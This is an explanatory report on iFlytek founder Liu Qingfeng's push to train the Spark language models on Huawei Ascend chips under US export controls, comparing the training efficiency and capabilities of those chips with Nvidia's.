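# Liu Qingfeng on Domestic Computing Power, Huawei Ascend Chips and US Export Controls

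## Who is Liu Qingfeng, and why could his company not buy Nvidia's best chips?

Liu Qingfeng is the founder and chairman of iFlytek, a Hefei-based Chinese company that makes speech recognition, translation and other AI products. He started it in 1999, while he was a doctoral student at the University of Science and Technology of China, and he is a deputy to the National People's Congress, the national legislature. Since 2023 iFlytek has also developed a family of large language models called Spark (Xinghuo in Chinese). Liu has made an unusual commitment to train Spark on AI chips designed by Chinese firms, mainly Huawei's Ascend line, instead of the Nvidia chips that dominate the field elsewhere. He presents this as a strategy for the whole country, but iFlytek also had few alternatives because the US government had cut it off from American technology in 2019.

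iFlytek's largest shareholder is China Mobile, a state-owned telephone operator. At the end of 2025 China Mobile held 10.03% of the company and Liu held 5.55% in his own name, according to a summary of the annual report, iFlytek's *2025 年年度报告摘要* (2026). A later increase in the number of shares has diluted both stakes. But iFlytek says in a prospectus for new shares, *2025年度向特定对象发行 A股股票募集说明书* (2026), that it has no controlling shareholder and that Liu is its "actual controller", a term in Chinese securities law for the person who directs a company in fact. In September 2025 he controlled 11.37% of the votes through his own shares, those of a company he controls, and votes delegated to him by other shareholders. In the same document, iFlytek calls itself part of China's "national team" in AI and names governments and large enterprises as the main customers of core businesses such as education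 and smart cities.

### What a large model needs from its chips

Language models use AI chips for both training and inference. In training, the chip runs text through the model, measures the error in the model's predictions, and adjusts the parameters (the numbers that encode what the model has learned) to reduce that error, repeating the process many thousands of times. In inference, the parameters stay fixed and the model answers requests. Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so developers use processors such as Nvidia's A100, which do many multiplications at once.

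A single chip or a handful can serve a request, but training a large model takes far more. A common rule of thumb is that training requires six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Training a model of 100 billion parameters on two trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹², or 1.2 × 10²⁴, operations. An A100 performs at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so one chip would need about 300 years. Ten thousand chips would need eleven days if they lost no speed by working together.

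No single chip could hold this model during training, which takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 1.6 terabytes here, while an A100 has at most 80 gigabytes. Developers therefore split the model and the text across a cluster, a large group of linked chips. The chips must exchange their results at every step before the next can begin, so they sit idle when the links are slow. The useful speed of a cluster depends on the links and the software almost as much as on the chips, which American officials had in mind when they wrote their first rules on AI chips.

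### A restriction on one buyer

Those rules came in 2022, but iFlytek's troubles began three years earlier, for a different reason. On 9 October 2019 the US Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, a register of organisations to which nobody may export controlled US goods and technology without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the office that runs US export controls, named 28 Chinese organisations in *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019). Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang, in China's far west. The other eight were companies, including iFlytek, the camera maker Hikvision and the facial-recognition firm SenseTime, and the Bureau accused them of "enabling" what the police did. It described all 28 as implicated in human rights abuses against Uighurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in the region, whom the Chinese state was arbitrarily detaining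 in large numbers and watching with advanced surveillance technology.

To list an organisation, the Bureau must have reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that the organisation acts against US national security or foreign policy interests. The Bureau's notice included no facts specific to iFlytek. Human Rights Watch had reported two years earlier that the Chinese authorities were collecting voice samples to use with iFlytek's speaker-identification technology.

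Anyone supplying iFlytek with any item "subject to the EAR" (the US Export Administration Regulations) needs a licence. The Bureau reviews applications for a few categories case by case, including goods that protect against chemical or biological agents. For everything else, including chips, it starts from a presumption of denial. The requirement applies whether iFlytek is the purchaser, an intermediary or the end user, so a distributor cannot lawfully buy on its behalf without one. Getting off the list is harder than getting on it, because a committee of several departments adds a name by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote.

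The 2019 text has two limits that mattered later. It governs goods that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within China, and on its face it does not cover computing time that a listed company rents on someone else's machines. It also covers only items subject to US rules, which include American-made goods and some foreign-made ones. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but a Taiwanese company manufactures them.

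On the day the listing took effect, Liu wrote to his staff that iFlytek would appeal (TechNode, 2019) and that it had a contingency plan for this event. *Chinese Reaction to Fall 2019 U.S. AI-Related Initiatives*, a survey by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the line "No power can stop us." LINE Today quoted another, "We will not be strangled." Liu was confident because iFlytek had developed its core technology itself and owned the rights to it. That argument is about software, though, and a company that owns all its code can still depend on another company's processors to run it.

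Later that month, according to Ma (2019) in *iFlytek banking on third-party developers for platform growth*, Liu said that the company already trained its AI on domestic servers and cloud platforms, had stocked up on US chips, and was looking for homegrown replacements with Chinese suppliers. He called the restrictions a short-term challenge but a long-term strategic opportunity for Chinese industry. Using domestic servers does not show that iFlytek could do without American chips, because Chinese manufacturers also build servers around imported processors, and a company with no need of American chips has little reason to stockpile them. *After U.S. blacklisting, iFlytek chief says firm will stick to law* (Goh, Sun and Ruwitch, 2019) reports that Liu answered "Not many" when asked in November whether iFlytek had many US suppliers. He also said that the company would not infringe on privacy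 or human rights.

Others in China were more worried. Tie Liu, a technology commentator quoted by CSET, wrote on the day of the letter that Chinese AI companies relied on Nvidia's specialised chips and that domestic ones were worse. He argued that the listing would force them to buy Chinese chips anyway, which would help the country's chip industry after a "very painful" adjustment.

For a while, iFlytek's results were consistent with Liu's assurances. Its net profit for the first nine months of 2019 rose by about 70%, to 373.59 million yuan, though nearly all of that period came before the listing. A year later, he was still saying that the blacklisting had barely affected the company. In Global Times' *iFlyTek largely unaffected by US blacklisting* (2020), he mentioned Qualcomm communications modules for translation devices and US chips for some in-car products, which iFlytek had stockpiled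 in advance. He called the listing an excuse to clamp down on Chinese businesses that were expanding abroad. None of the components he mentioned were for a training cluster. In 2020 iFlytek was selling speech recognition, which needs far less computing than a large language model, so Liu's assurances from those years are poor evidence of how the company would fare once it needed thousands of chips.

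### From listed buyers to listed chips

In 2022 the United States began to restrict the chips themselves, regardless of the buyer in China. The first restrictions on Nvidia and its rival AMD became public on 1 September, and the full policy followed on 7 October (CSIS, *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, 2022). The new rule added advanced computing chips, and computers that contain them, to the list of controlled goods, and required licences for items bound for supercomputers and chip production in China (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). The limits on chipmaking equipment took effect at once, and those on advanced chips took effect on 21 October (Bureau of Industry and Security, press release, 2022).

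The rationale had also changed. At a briefing on 13 October, officials explained that the controls reflected a new aim in key technologies, to "maintain as large of a lead as possible", in the words of the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan (Arnold & Porter, 2022). iFlytek had been put on a list because of surveillance in Xinjiang, but the concern was now computing power itself, and it applied to every AI developer in China.

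The rule restricted a chip only if it was fast and had links that could move at least 600 gigabytes a second. The A100 met both tests. Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with its links cut to 400 gigabytes a second, and for about a year an ordinary Chinese company could buy it legally. iFlytek could not, because the restrictions on it applied to the company itself and covered weaker chips as well.

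The same rule also tightened that older restriction. The Bureau widened the range of foreign-made items that need a licence when they go to any of 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, a different group from the 28 of 2019, which were mostly police bureaus. Adminso, a business website, lists iFlytek among the organisations covered by the change, and Caixin Global's *iFlytek to Funnel 330 Million From Fundraiser Into Leasing Domestic AI Muscle* (2025) dates a tightening of sanctions on the company to October 2022. Hogan Lovells' *BIS imposes significant new export controls on China regarding semiconductors and supercomputers* explains that the Bureau used a "foreign direct product" rule, which applies US law to goods made abroad when they derive from US technology. Manufacture in Taiwan therefore no longer gave a company in iFlytek's position much of a way around the list.

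No public statement by Liu on the October 2022 rules has come to light. The new sanctions disrupted existing orders and forced iFlytek to adjust its supply chain, according to *iFlytek flying lower and lower as US sanctions bite*, a 2023 article in the Chinese business outlet Jiemian. That account is hard to reconcile with the untroubled tone of 2019 and 2020.

On 17 October 2023 the Commerce Department closed the loophole that had allowed sales of the A800. It dropped link speed as a test and instead used total processing performance and performance density, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2023). Total processing performance is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The A100 scores 312 × 16, or 4,992, and the strictest controls begin at 4,800. The A800 had slower links but the same score,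 so it was banned too. Performance density is the score divided by the chip's area, and limiting it stops manufacturers from avoiding the controls by selling several small chips in place of a large one. The department's stated purpose, in the title of its announcement, was to address "National Security Concerns Posed by PRC Military Modernization".

iFlytek's answer came within days, and it was about a substitute. At a results briefing on 19 October the company said that it was using Huawei's Ascend 910B and considered the chip to have reached the level of the A100, as Li reported in *Chinese AI tech giant iFlytek said Huawei's AI chip Ascend 910B reaches...*. The two companies had been working together on AI since early 2023, so the project was older than the rule. On 24 October iFlytek announced a joint computing platform with Huawei, Feixing No. 1, and Jiemian's *iFlytek experiences significant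 stock loss despite good news* presents the partnership as a response to the US restrictions. The remarks by Liu in that article are about the new version of Spark and how it compared with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They do not address the rule.

### Why later changes mattered less to iFlytek

Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, to comply with the 2023 limits. The US government restricted that chip too in April 2025, then relented in the summer. It loosened its policy further in January 2026, when it decided to review applications to sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to Chinese customers case by case instead of presuming refusal.

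For most Chinese AI companies, these decisions determine which Nvidia chips they can buy. Unlisted developers could lawfully buy the A800, the H20 and the H200, each for a time, and so stay with Nvidia and the software their engineers already knew. iFlytek, however, is also restricted by name. Relaxing the policy on a type of chip does not lift that restriction, and under the 2019 terms an application to ship an H200 to iFlytek would still face a presumption of denial.

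Liu's commitment to domestic chips was therefore only partly a choice. From October 2019 onwards, iFlytek could not place an ordinary order for the hardware its competitors used. It could still have trained smaller models, rented computing from others, or built its products on a model that someone else had trained. It also had more than one Chinese supplier, and it works with the chip designers Cambricon and Hygon as well as with Huawei. Given these options, Caixin Global slightly overstated the case when it wrote that sanctions forced iFlytek to abandon Nvidia.

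## What did iFlytek and Huawei build, and is Spark trained only on Chinese chips?

iFlytek and Huawei began working together a few months before the first version of Spark came out in May 2023, and much of their joint work was on software. Developers build a language model from standard calculations called operators, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, and each kind of chip needs its own code for each operator. Nvidia's customers get most of that code ready-made, but the code for Ascend needed more work. iFlytek's annual report for 2023, *2023 年年度报告* (2024), describes a joint team of several hundred people who optimised the operators and made the chips more efficient. Huawei (2023) announced that the two companies had started another project in September 2023, on the network that links the machines in a data centre.

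They presented the resulting platform, Feixing No. 1, at iFlytek's developer festival in Hefei on 24 October 2023. Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, helped present the event, according to China Daily's *iFlytek unveils latest version of its large language model* (2023). Liu said that Spark would now start larger-scale training on the platform, with GPT-4 as the target. Li (2023) relays this remark from a Chinese financial site. iFlytek calls Feixing No. 1 the first domestic platform with 10,000 cards that can support training a trillion-parameter model. A card is a circuit board that carries an AI chip and its memory.

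Reports of the launch mention Ascend without a model number. The chip is almost certainly the 910B, because iFlytek said five days before the launch that it was using the 910B, and CSET lists the company among the chip's buyers. Most versions of the 910B have 64 gigabytes of memory, so 10,000 of them hold 640 terabytes. A trillion-parameter model needs about 16 terabytes during training, so it would fit easily. Training a model is much harder than fitting it in memory, however, and iFlytek's current flagship has 293 billion parameters.

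### Why a large cluster must restart quickly

When thousands of cards work in step, a fault in one can stop them all. Developers therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters and other values needed to resume training. After a fault, they load the latest checkpoint and repeat the training done since it was saved. In a customer case study on Feixing No. 1, Huawei says that a cluster with thousands of cards has about one fault a day and takes at least 15 minutes to resume training.

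Fifteen minutes is only 1% of a day, but on 10,000 cards it wastes 2,500 card-hours each time. If the cluster saves a checkpoint every two hours, the average fault also destroys an hour of training, which must be repeated. Saving more often can slow training, because a checkpoint for a model of 100 billion parameters takes up more than a terabyte and the chips may have to wait while the storage system writes it.

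Huawei addressed this with faster storage. iFlytek had been using separate systems from several vendors, and Huawei supplied its own OceanStor equipment, which holds dozens of petabytes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes) and moves data on the order of a terabyte a second, so a checkpoint takes seconds to read or write. Huawei says in its marketing that training now resumes within one minute, but this figure covers only the restart. Huawei gives no fault rate for the full 10,000 cards, where faults should be more frequent because there are more cards to fail.

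iFlytek announced Feixing No. 2 exactly a year after the first platform. iFlytek's *2024 年年度报告* (2025) names three partners: iFlytek, Huawei and a local data company, Hefei Big Data Asset Operation. The report promises another leap in the size of the cluster but gives no chip type and no number of cards. Its wording also differs between the two platforms. In October 2023 the partners put Feixing No. 1 "into use" (*qiyong*), while in October 2024 they "started" Feixing No. 2 (*qidong*), a word that would also suit the beginning of construction. Meanwhile iFlytek has turned its experience with the first platform into a product, and has sold computing centres to cities including Jinan, Wenzhou and Guiyang.

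### The Spark models

Spark 3.5, announced in January 2024, was the first model that iFlytek said it had trained on Feixing No. 1. Caixin's *Daily Tech Roundup* (2024) reported that the company had trained it only on Ascend chips. iFlytek and its developers made the comparisons in the table below.

| Model | Released | Announced details | Developers' own comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spark 3.5 | 30 January 2024 | On the order of 100 billion parameters; Feixing No. 1 | Ahead of GPT-4 Turbo in language understanding and mathematics; 96% of its level in code |
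| Spark 4.0 | 27 June 2024 | Feixing No. 1 | Level with GPT-4 Turbo; first on 8 of 12 test sets |
| Spark 4.0 Turbo | 24 October 2024 | Announced with Feixing No. 2 | Ahead of GPT-4o in mathematics and code; first on 9 of 14 test sets |
| Spark X1 | 15 January 2025 | Reasoning model, developed with Huawei | Ahead of OpenAI's o1 on some mathematics exams |
| Spark X2.5 | 7 September 2026 | 293 billion parameters, 30 billion active; context window of 256,000 tokens | Strong results on general tasks |
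| Spark X2.6 | 22 October 2026 | 293 billion parameters, 30 billion active; context window of 1 million tokens | Comparable to leading systems on several benchmarks |

X1 was iFlytek's first reasoning model, a type that works through a problem in steps before it answers. The company upgraded it in April 2025 and released Spark X2 in February 2026. X2.5 followed in September, priced at 1.6 yuan per million input tokens and 6 yuan per million output tokens, according to IT Home's *科大讯飞星火X2.5模型发布* (2026).

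X2.5 and X2.6 are both mixtures of experts, which means that each token passes through only some of the model's sub-networks. Only 30 billion of the 293 billion parameters are active for each token, so the arithmetic is about a tenth of what an ordinary model of that size would need. But the cluster must still hold all 293 billion parameters and send each token to the chips that hold the right experts, which adds traffic between chips. The two models are the same size and came out only six weeks apart, so X2.6 is probably X2.5 with further training.

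The longer context window needs more memory. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache to avoid recalculating them. The cache grows with the text and soon exceeds the capacity of a chip with little memory. iFlytek spread the cache over four levels of domestic hardware, and Liu said that the share of lookups that find a stored result rose from 63% to 95.7%, as reported in Jiemian's *要“用得起”也要“用得好”，科大讯飞为行业重算AI“成本账”* (2026). The X2.6 family also includes two small models, with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, that run on a user's own device.

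Few of iFlytek's performance claims come with independent support. Liu Jiaxin's report for the state broadcaster CGTN, *China releases Spark X1 deep reasoning model*, attributes the comparison with o1 to the researchers who presented the model. Some results also look better because iFlytek chose an older model for comparison. When it announced in October 2024 that Spark had overtaken GPT-4 Turbo in every core ability, GPT-4 Turbo was almost a year old.

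The company cites outside rankings. In August 2023 the Chinese edition of *MIT Technology Review* called Spark the "smartest" Chinese model, and a research institute of the state news agency Xinhua put it first. In January 2024 the Guoyan Institute of Economic Research ranked it best in China. That institute is affiliated with a research centre of the State Council, China's cabinet, so it is not very independent of a firm that calls itself part of the "national team". A bigger problem is that the two August rankings came before Feixing No. 1 opened, and the January one was almost certainly based on a version older than Spark 3.5, which came out on the 30th of that month. The rankings therefore don't show how good a model trained on Ascend is.

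X2.6 should be easier to judge, because iFlytek has released it as an open model that outsiders can run and test. Liu has said that it does better in state-owned enterprises, schools, hospitals and courts than its public benchmark scores suggest, according to Global Times' *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model based on fully domestic computing power* (2026). That may be true, since iFlytek has long experience in those markets, but only people with access to its customers can check.

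### Who makes the chips?

Huawei designs the Ascend chips but does not make all of their parts. The Taiwanese company TSMC made the first generation, the Ascend 910 of 2019, until US rules cut Huawei off from foreign foundries in 2020. The 910B appeared in Huawei's technical documents in 2022. According to CSET, it is made by SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, which is believed to use its 7-nanometre process, the most advanced it had at the time.

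CSET compared the specifications of the Ascend 910 and 910B and found signs of manufacturing problems. The 910 has 30 to 32 active cores, the units that do the calculations, while the 910B has only 20 to 25. Either SMIC's process left so many defects that Huawei had to switch some cores off, or Huawei shrank the design to get more chips out of a limited supply of silicon wafers. The stated peak speed still rose from 320 to 400 trillion operations a second. Half of that gain came from a higher clock speed, a quarter from an extra calculating unit in each core, and a quarter from a change in how Huawei counts operations.

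Some of these chips also contain foreign parts. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found a TSMC-made die (the piece of silicon that does the computing) in a 910B, four years after TSMC was supposed to have stopped supplying Huawei. A year later it found TSMC dies in samples of the 910C, along with memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. CSET's analysis, which predates both discoveries, identifies the 910B's memory as HBM2e, a fast type that manufacturers stack beside the processor. No Chinese company was mass-producing HBM2e when the chip came out.

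It is not known whether the cards in Feixing No. 1 contain TSMC dies. Spark's hardware is domestic in the sense that a Chinese company designed the chips. Liu's phrase "independent and controllable" also implies that no foreign government can cut off the supply. A chip with a Taiwanese die or Korean memory would not meet that standard.

### Did every stage of training run on Ascend?

Training has several stages. In pre-training, which usually takes most of the computation, a model learns from trillions of tokens of text. Post-training then shapes its behaviour with selected examples and with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers and learns from their scores. A company can run one stage on Chinese chips and another on Nvidia's and still say that it trained the model on Chinese chips. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, Tech Buzz China and Cunningham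 (2026) point out that reports that DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese AI developer, used Ascend chips to train its V4 model did not establish that it used them for pre-training.

iFlytek's claim is broader, and in the case of Spark 3.5 the timing allows it. The model came out 98 days after the launch of Feixing No. 1. Ten thousand 910Bs running at 30% of their peak speed, the rate that Huawei has reported for a well-tuned run of its own, would pre-train a model of 100 billion parameters on two trillion tokens in about 12 days. At 10% they would need 35. iFlytek has not confirmed these assumptions, but they leave plenty of room for error.

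The annual reports do not make clear whether iFlytek trained Spark 3.5 from scratch or started with the parameters of an earlier version. iFlytek calls it the first publicly available model trained on a fully domestic platform, which implies that at least part of the training of Spark 1.0 to 3.0 ran on other hardware. If Spark 3.5 started with parameters from one of those versions, it may depend partly on that earlier training. For the later models, Jiemian writes that several generations of Spark went through initial training, further training and deployment on domestic platforms, but its account follows iFlytek's own. Huawei also says that iFlytek trained Spark on Feixing No. 1, but Huawei sold the equipment, so it is not an independent source.

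Besides Huawei's Ascend, iFlytek has now adapted its training software to two other domestic chips, Cambricon's MLU590 and Hygon's BW1000. On 20 August 2026, iFlytek and Hygon opened a joint laboratory to work on Hygon's general-purpose processors and AI accelerators, according to Securities Times' *科大讯飞与海光信息共建“星光联合实验室”*. Liu unveiled it with Li Jun, a Hygon director who also chairs the computer maker Sugon, according to AI云科技汇's *科大讯飞与海光信息共建“星光联合实验室”* (2026). A second and third supplier would make iFlytek less dependent on Huawei, though each new chip needs its own operators and tuning.

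iFlytek has not entirely given up on Nvidia's platform. China Daily's *Applications drive iFlytek's smart tech expansion* (2026) paraphrases Liu as saying in an October 2026 interview that the company's system can train on both Nvidia's and Chinese platforms. Liu was explaining why developers and governments abroad choose iFlytek, and many of them can buy Nvidia chips freely. His remark shows that iFlytek maintains software for both platforms, but it is not evidence that the company trained any version of Spark on Nvidia chips. Supporting both is sensible for an exporter but fits poorly with iFlytek's insistence on domestic hardware. At the launch of X2.6 a few days earlier, Liu had said that only training one's own model on domestic compute counts as real independence, according to The Paper's *科大讯飞发布端云一体星火X2.6及系列产品，推动全国产AI迈向规模化应用* (2026).

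### Was iFlytek the only one?

In March 2025 Liu said that iFlytek was the only company with a model of this kind. The annual report published the following month made a narrower claim, that Spark is the only model trained on a fully domestic platform among the general-purpose models that anyone in China can download.

Without those qualifications the claim would be wrong. Huawei trained PanGu-α, a model with up to 200 billion parameters, on 2,048 of its Ascend chips in 2021, two years before the first version of Spark. Huawei aimed its PanGu line mainly at business customers, so iFlytek could exclude it by counting only models open to the public. That argument is weaker for the state-owned operator China Telecom, which announced in September 2024 that it had trained large models on a Chinese cluster of 10,000 cards. China Telecom published the parameters of one of them, TeleChat2-115B, for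 anyone to download, so iFlytek's claim holds only if "download" means a consumer app.

Since then, companies have trained more large models on Chinese chips. Huawei trained a newer model, Pangu Ultra, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. In June 2026 the delivery company Meituan finished LongCat 2.0, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which about 48 billion are active on average. Meituan says it used more than 50,000 domestic chips, five times as many as Feixing No. 1 has, and never had to return to an earlier checkpoint because of a failed run. It did not name the chip, but Tech Buzz China and Cunningham infer that it was a 910B or something similar, because Meituan described it as having less than 80 gigabytes of memory, which rules out the newer Ascend models. They estimate that the training took 10²⁵ operations and find Meituan's account technically feasible, though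 nobody outside the company can verify it.

China Telecom has offered the most direct evidence. For three days in late November 2026, it livestreamed the monitoring system of a training run on more than 8,000 Ascend cards, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026). In early December it released Xing4.1-Preview, a model with 285 billion parameters, about the size of Spark X2.6. Chinese media reported that the company had trained the model entirely on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has confirmed that it pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on domestic chips.

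DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a weaker case. A team led by the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute post-trained the model on Ascend 910C chips in 2026, but DeepSeek had already pre-trained it. Much of post-training consists of generating answers, which resembles inference and suits Huawei's chips better than pre-training does. This work would not meet Liu's standard, which requires a company to train its own model.

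iFlytek's own language has shifted too. In August 2026 its president, Wu Xiaoru, told investors that the next Spark model would reach the top tier in China for coding and value for money, Securities Times reports. Wu added that it would keep its lead among general-purpose models trained entirely on domestic compute, a claim that makes sense only if there are others.

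## How much slower and costlier is training on Ascend, by Liu's own account?

In 2023 Liu told the Yabuli forum, a gathering of Chinese entrepreneurs, that the AI processor his team was working on with Huawei was as capable as Nvidia's A100, according to T0@st in *Huawei AI GPUs Reportedly as Performant as NVIDIA A100*. iFlytek made the same claim for the 910B at its results briefing that October, but neither Liu nor the company named a task on which the chips were equal.

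The company gave lower numbers at its annual results meeting on 22 April 2025, which Liu attended. iFlytek's record of the meeting, *投资者关系活动记录表* (2025), contains two sets of figures. In one answer, the company said training efficiency on the 910B was 55% of the A100's before the engineers optimised it and 85% afterwards. In another, it said efficiency for general models and reasoning models like OpenAI's o1 had risen from 30–50% of the A100's to 85–95% or more.

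Liu used a different measure in a WeChat statement the same year, Jiang reports in *Tech war*. He said the 910B's training efficiency had risen from 25% of the A800's at the end of 2024 to 73%. In the record of the April 2026 results meeting, the company compared its 910B cluster with an A800 cluster of the same size. The 910B cluster had started at 30% on two tasks and reached 84% in reinforcement learning with long chains of reasoning and 93% in training mixture-of-experts models. Coverage of iFlytek's developer festival in October 2026 repeated both gains, but the charts in iFlytek's slides for the April meeting, *2025年年度暨2026年第一季度业绩说明会* (2026), date the 84% to June 2025 and the 93% to October 2025.

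If a cluster runs at a fraction *e* of the Nvidia chip's efficiency, the same job on the same number of chips takes 1/*e* times as long. At 25% it takes four times as long, and at 73% about 1.4 times. The last column of the table applies this to a job that would take 30 days on the Nvidia chip.

| Date reached or stated | Task | Yardstick | Efficiency, before and after | Length of a 30-day job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
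| 2023 | Not stated | A100 | Equal | 30 days |
| April 2025 | Spark training in general | A100 | 55% to 85% | 55 days, then 35 |
| April 2025 | General and reasoning models | A100 | 30–50% to 85–95% | 60–100 days, then 32–35 |
| 2025 | Not stated | A800 | 25% to 73% | 120 days, then 41 |
| June 2025 | Reinforcement learning with long reasoning | A800 | 30% to 84% | 100 days, then 36 |
| October 2025 | Mixture-of-experts training | A800 | 30% to 93% | 100 days, then 32 |
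| April 2026 | Long-context training of a small model, X2-flash | A800 | 20% to 90% (estimate) | 150 days, then 33 |

A company can also make up for low efficiency by using more chips. At 73% of the A800's efficiency, it would need about 13,700 Ascend chips to do the work of 10,000 A800s in the same time, and somewhat more in practice because larger clusters spend more time on communication between chips.

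### Why the figures seem to conflict

The 2023 claim was about a chip, while the later figures are for whole clusters running real training software. According to the specifications in iFlytek's slides, the 910B does match the A100 in arithmetic performance.

| | A100 | A800 | H200 | 910B | 910C | 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (trillion 16-bit operations a second) | 312 | 312 | 989 | 313 | 800 | 1,000 (8-bit) |
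| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 80 | 141 | 64 | 128 | 144 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 2 | 2 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Links within a server (gigabytes a second) | 600 | 400 | 900 | 392 | 784 | 2,000 |

CSET's higher speed for the 910B, 400 trillion operations per second, is probably for a faster version of the chip. No cluster runs at its peak speed. If an A800 reaches 40% of its peak in a training run, a 910B at 25% relative efficiency reaches only 10%. So a job can take four times as long on the 910B even if the two chips are equal on paper, and Liu's 2023 remark would have badly misled anyone who planned a training run around it.

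Most of the remaining spread comes from differences between tasks. iFlytek's charts show that efficiency drops whenever the company takes up a new method. It was 30% when engineers started on long-reasoning reinforcement learning in December 2024, and 30% again when they turned to mixture-of-experts models in March 2025, even though they had been tuning the same chips for other work since 2023. X2-flash, which uses a newer way of handling long texts, started at 20%. Relative efficiency therefore depends as much on the work iFlytek has put into a particular method as on the chip. Liu's 73% falls between two points on the reinforcement-learning chart, 64% and 75%, so his WeChat statement was probably about that task.

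In April 2025 the company told investors that reasoning models were training at 85% or more of the A100's efficiency, but its later chart shows that reinforcement learning for such models did not reach 84% of the A800's efficiency until June. The A800 is never faster than the A100, so the different baseline makes the mismatch worse. The April figure may have covered only pre-training, or it may have been optimistic.

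The A800 is a favorable comparison for Huawei's 910B because its chip-to-chip links were slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, close to the 910B's 392. Mixture-of-experts training depends heavily on these links, so the 93% would probably be lower against an A100, which has faster ones. iFlytek does not describe the A800 cluster in the comparison, and it could not have bought one in the ordinary way because it is on the US Entity List. No outside party has published a check of any of these percentages.

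### The months before a run begins

A cluster's efficiency measures how fast a job runs once it works, but getting it to work takes much longer on Ascend than on Nvidia's chips, and iFlytek's estimates of this delay have grown. In April 2025 the company said its models came out two to three months behind the industry's best because of gaps in the software for domestic chips. In his WeChat statement, Liu put the delay at three months per model. By the April 2026 meeting the estimate was three to six months for each major new algorithm, which developers with Nvidia chips could use straight away.

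Liu was blunter at the developer festival in October 2026, where he said that training a major version had often taken iFlytek a year when others needed three months, Jiemian reported. Slower computation can explain little of that nine-month difference, because at 84% efficiency a three-month run takes only about two and a half weeks longer.

He gave a similar example in an interview with National Business Daily, *暂不必担忧模型的失控，更迫切的问题就在眼前* (2026). He said a team working on a complex mathematical task could finish its checks in a month on Nvidia cards but might need half a year to get to 80% on domestic ones. He did not explain what the 80% measures. Research involves trying many ideas and keeping a few, so such a delay also limits how many ideas iFlytek can try.

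Much of the extra time goes on writing and tuning operators, but reinforcement learning adds another problem. One set of software generates the model's answers and another trains the model on them. Both must assign nearly the same probability to each word, or the model learns from inaccurate information about its own behaviour. iFlytek told investors that this was hard to achieve because of differences between operators and in how it splits the model across chips. In some cases the results agreed, but training was then too slow to be practical. The company says it also found and fixed many low-level bugs with Huawei. It gets little help from others because, according to Liu, most Chinese companies use domestic chips only for inference and have no training tools to share.

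At the April 2025 meeting, iFlytek said that the 910B did not support two techniques that DeepSeek had used to train its V3 model cheaply. One was training with 8-bit numbers (FP8), which take half the memory of 16-bit ones and which suitable chips process twice as fast. The other was DualPipe, a schedule DeepSeek devised that lets chips exchange data while they calculate. iFlytek nevertheless put the cost of one of its own training runs "on the same level" as V3's and expected it to fall as the chips improved. That comparison is hard to interpret because iFlytek's model at the time had 70 billion parameters and V3 has 671 billion. It also covers only the run itself, not the months of preparation.

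### Why long contexts and coding agents are harder

In 2026 the market moved towards work for which the 910B is poorly suited, such as coding agents. A coding agent is a model that reads a project's files, writes code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. Everything it reads and writes stays in its context, which can grow to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

All those tokens take up space in the key-value cache. If the model has 60 layers and stores 2,048 16-bit numbers per token in each, the cache needs about 246 kilobytes per token, or 63 gigabytes for 256,000 tokens. The cache of a single conversation would fill a 910B, leaving no room for the model. An H200 would still have more than half its memory free. At a million tokens, the cache alone would take up four 910Bs or two H200s.

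Memory bandwidth matters because the model produces one token at a time and, in the ordinary design, reads the whole cache for each one. Reading 63 gigabytes takes 39 milliseconds on the 910B, at 1.6 terabytes a second, and 13 milliseconds on the H200, at 4.8 terabytes a second. Developers can spread the cache over several chips, but the chips then have to exchange data, and the 910B's links are also less than half as fast as the H200's. Mixture-of-experts models add to the traffic between chips.

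Training an agent widens these gaps, because most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts at each task. iFlytek said in April 2026 that the 910B was five times less efficient than the H200 at this step, which it blamed on the way the chip handles communication. The H200 has only about three times the speed and memory bandwidth, and just over twice the memory and link speed, so the rest of the gap must come from how these limits combine and from the software.

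iFlytek partly solved the problem with X2-flash, a model with 30 billion parameters and a context window of 256,000 tokens. It used sparse attention, in which the model uses only some of the earlier tokens, and trained the model to predict several tokens at once. Sparse attention alone made generation at least twice as fast in the best case. The reported rise from 20% to 90% of the A800's training efficiency is labelled an estimate, and X2-flash is about a tenth the size of iFlytek's current flagship.

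### "Absent" from the boom

At its half-year results meeting on 21 August 2026, iFlytek admitted a roughly fivefold gap with the H200 in contexts above 256,000 tokens, complex agents and code training, according to Tang Chen's DoNews opinion column *刘庆峰交出科大讯飞半张AI答卷* (2026). The company had given the same figure in writing in April, but only for generating an agent's attempts. Tang reports Liu as saying that because of these limits iFlytek "seems to have been absent" from a market centred on code and agents. Another DoNews column, *多事之秋，科大讯飞半年报难托底* (2026), also reports the remark. Sixteen months before the meeting, the company had told investors that computing power was no longer an obstacle to its development.

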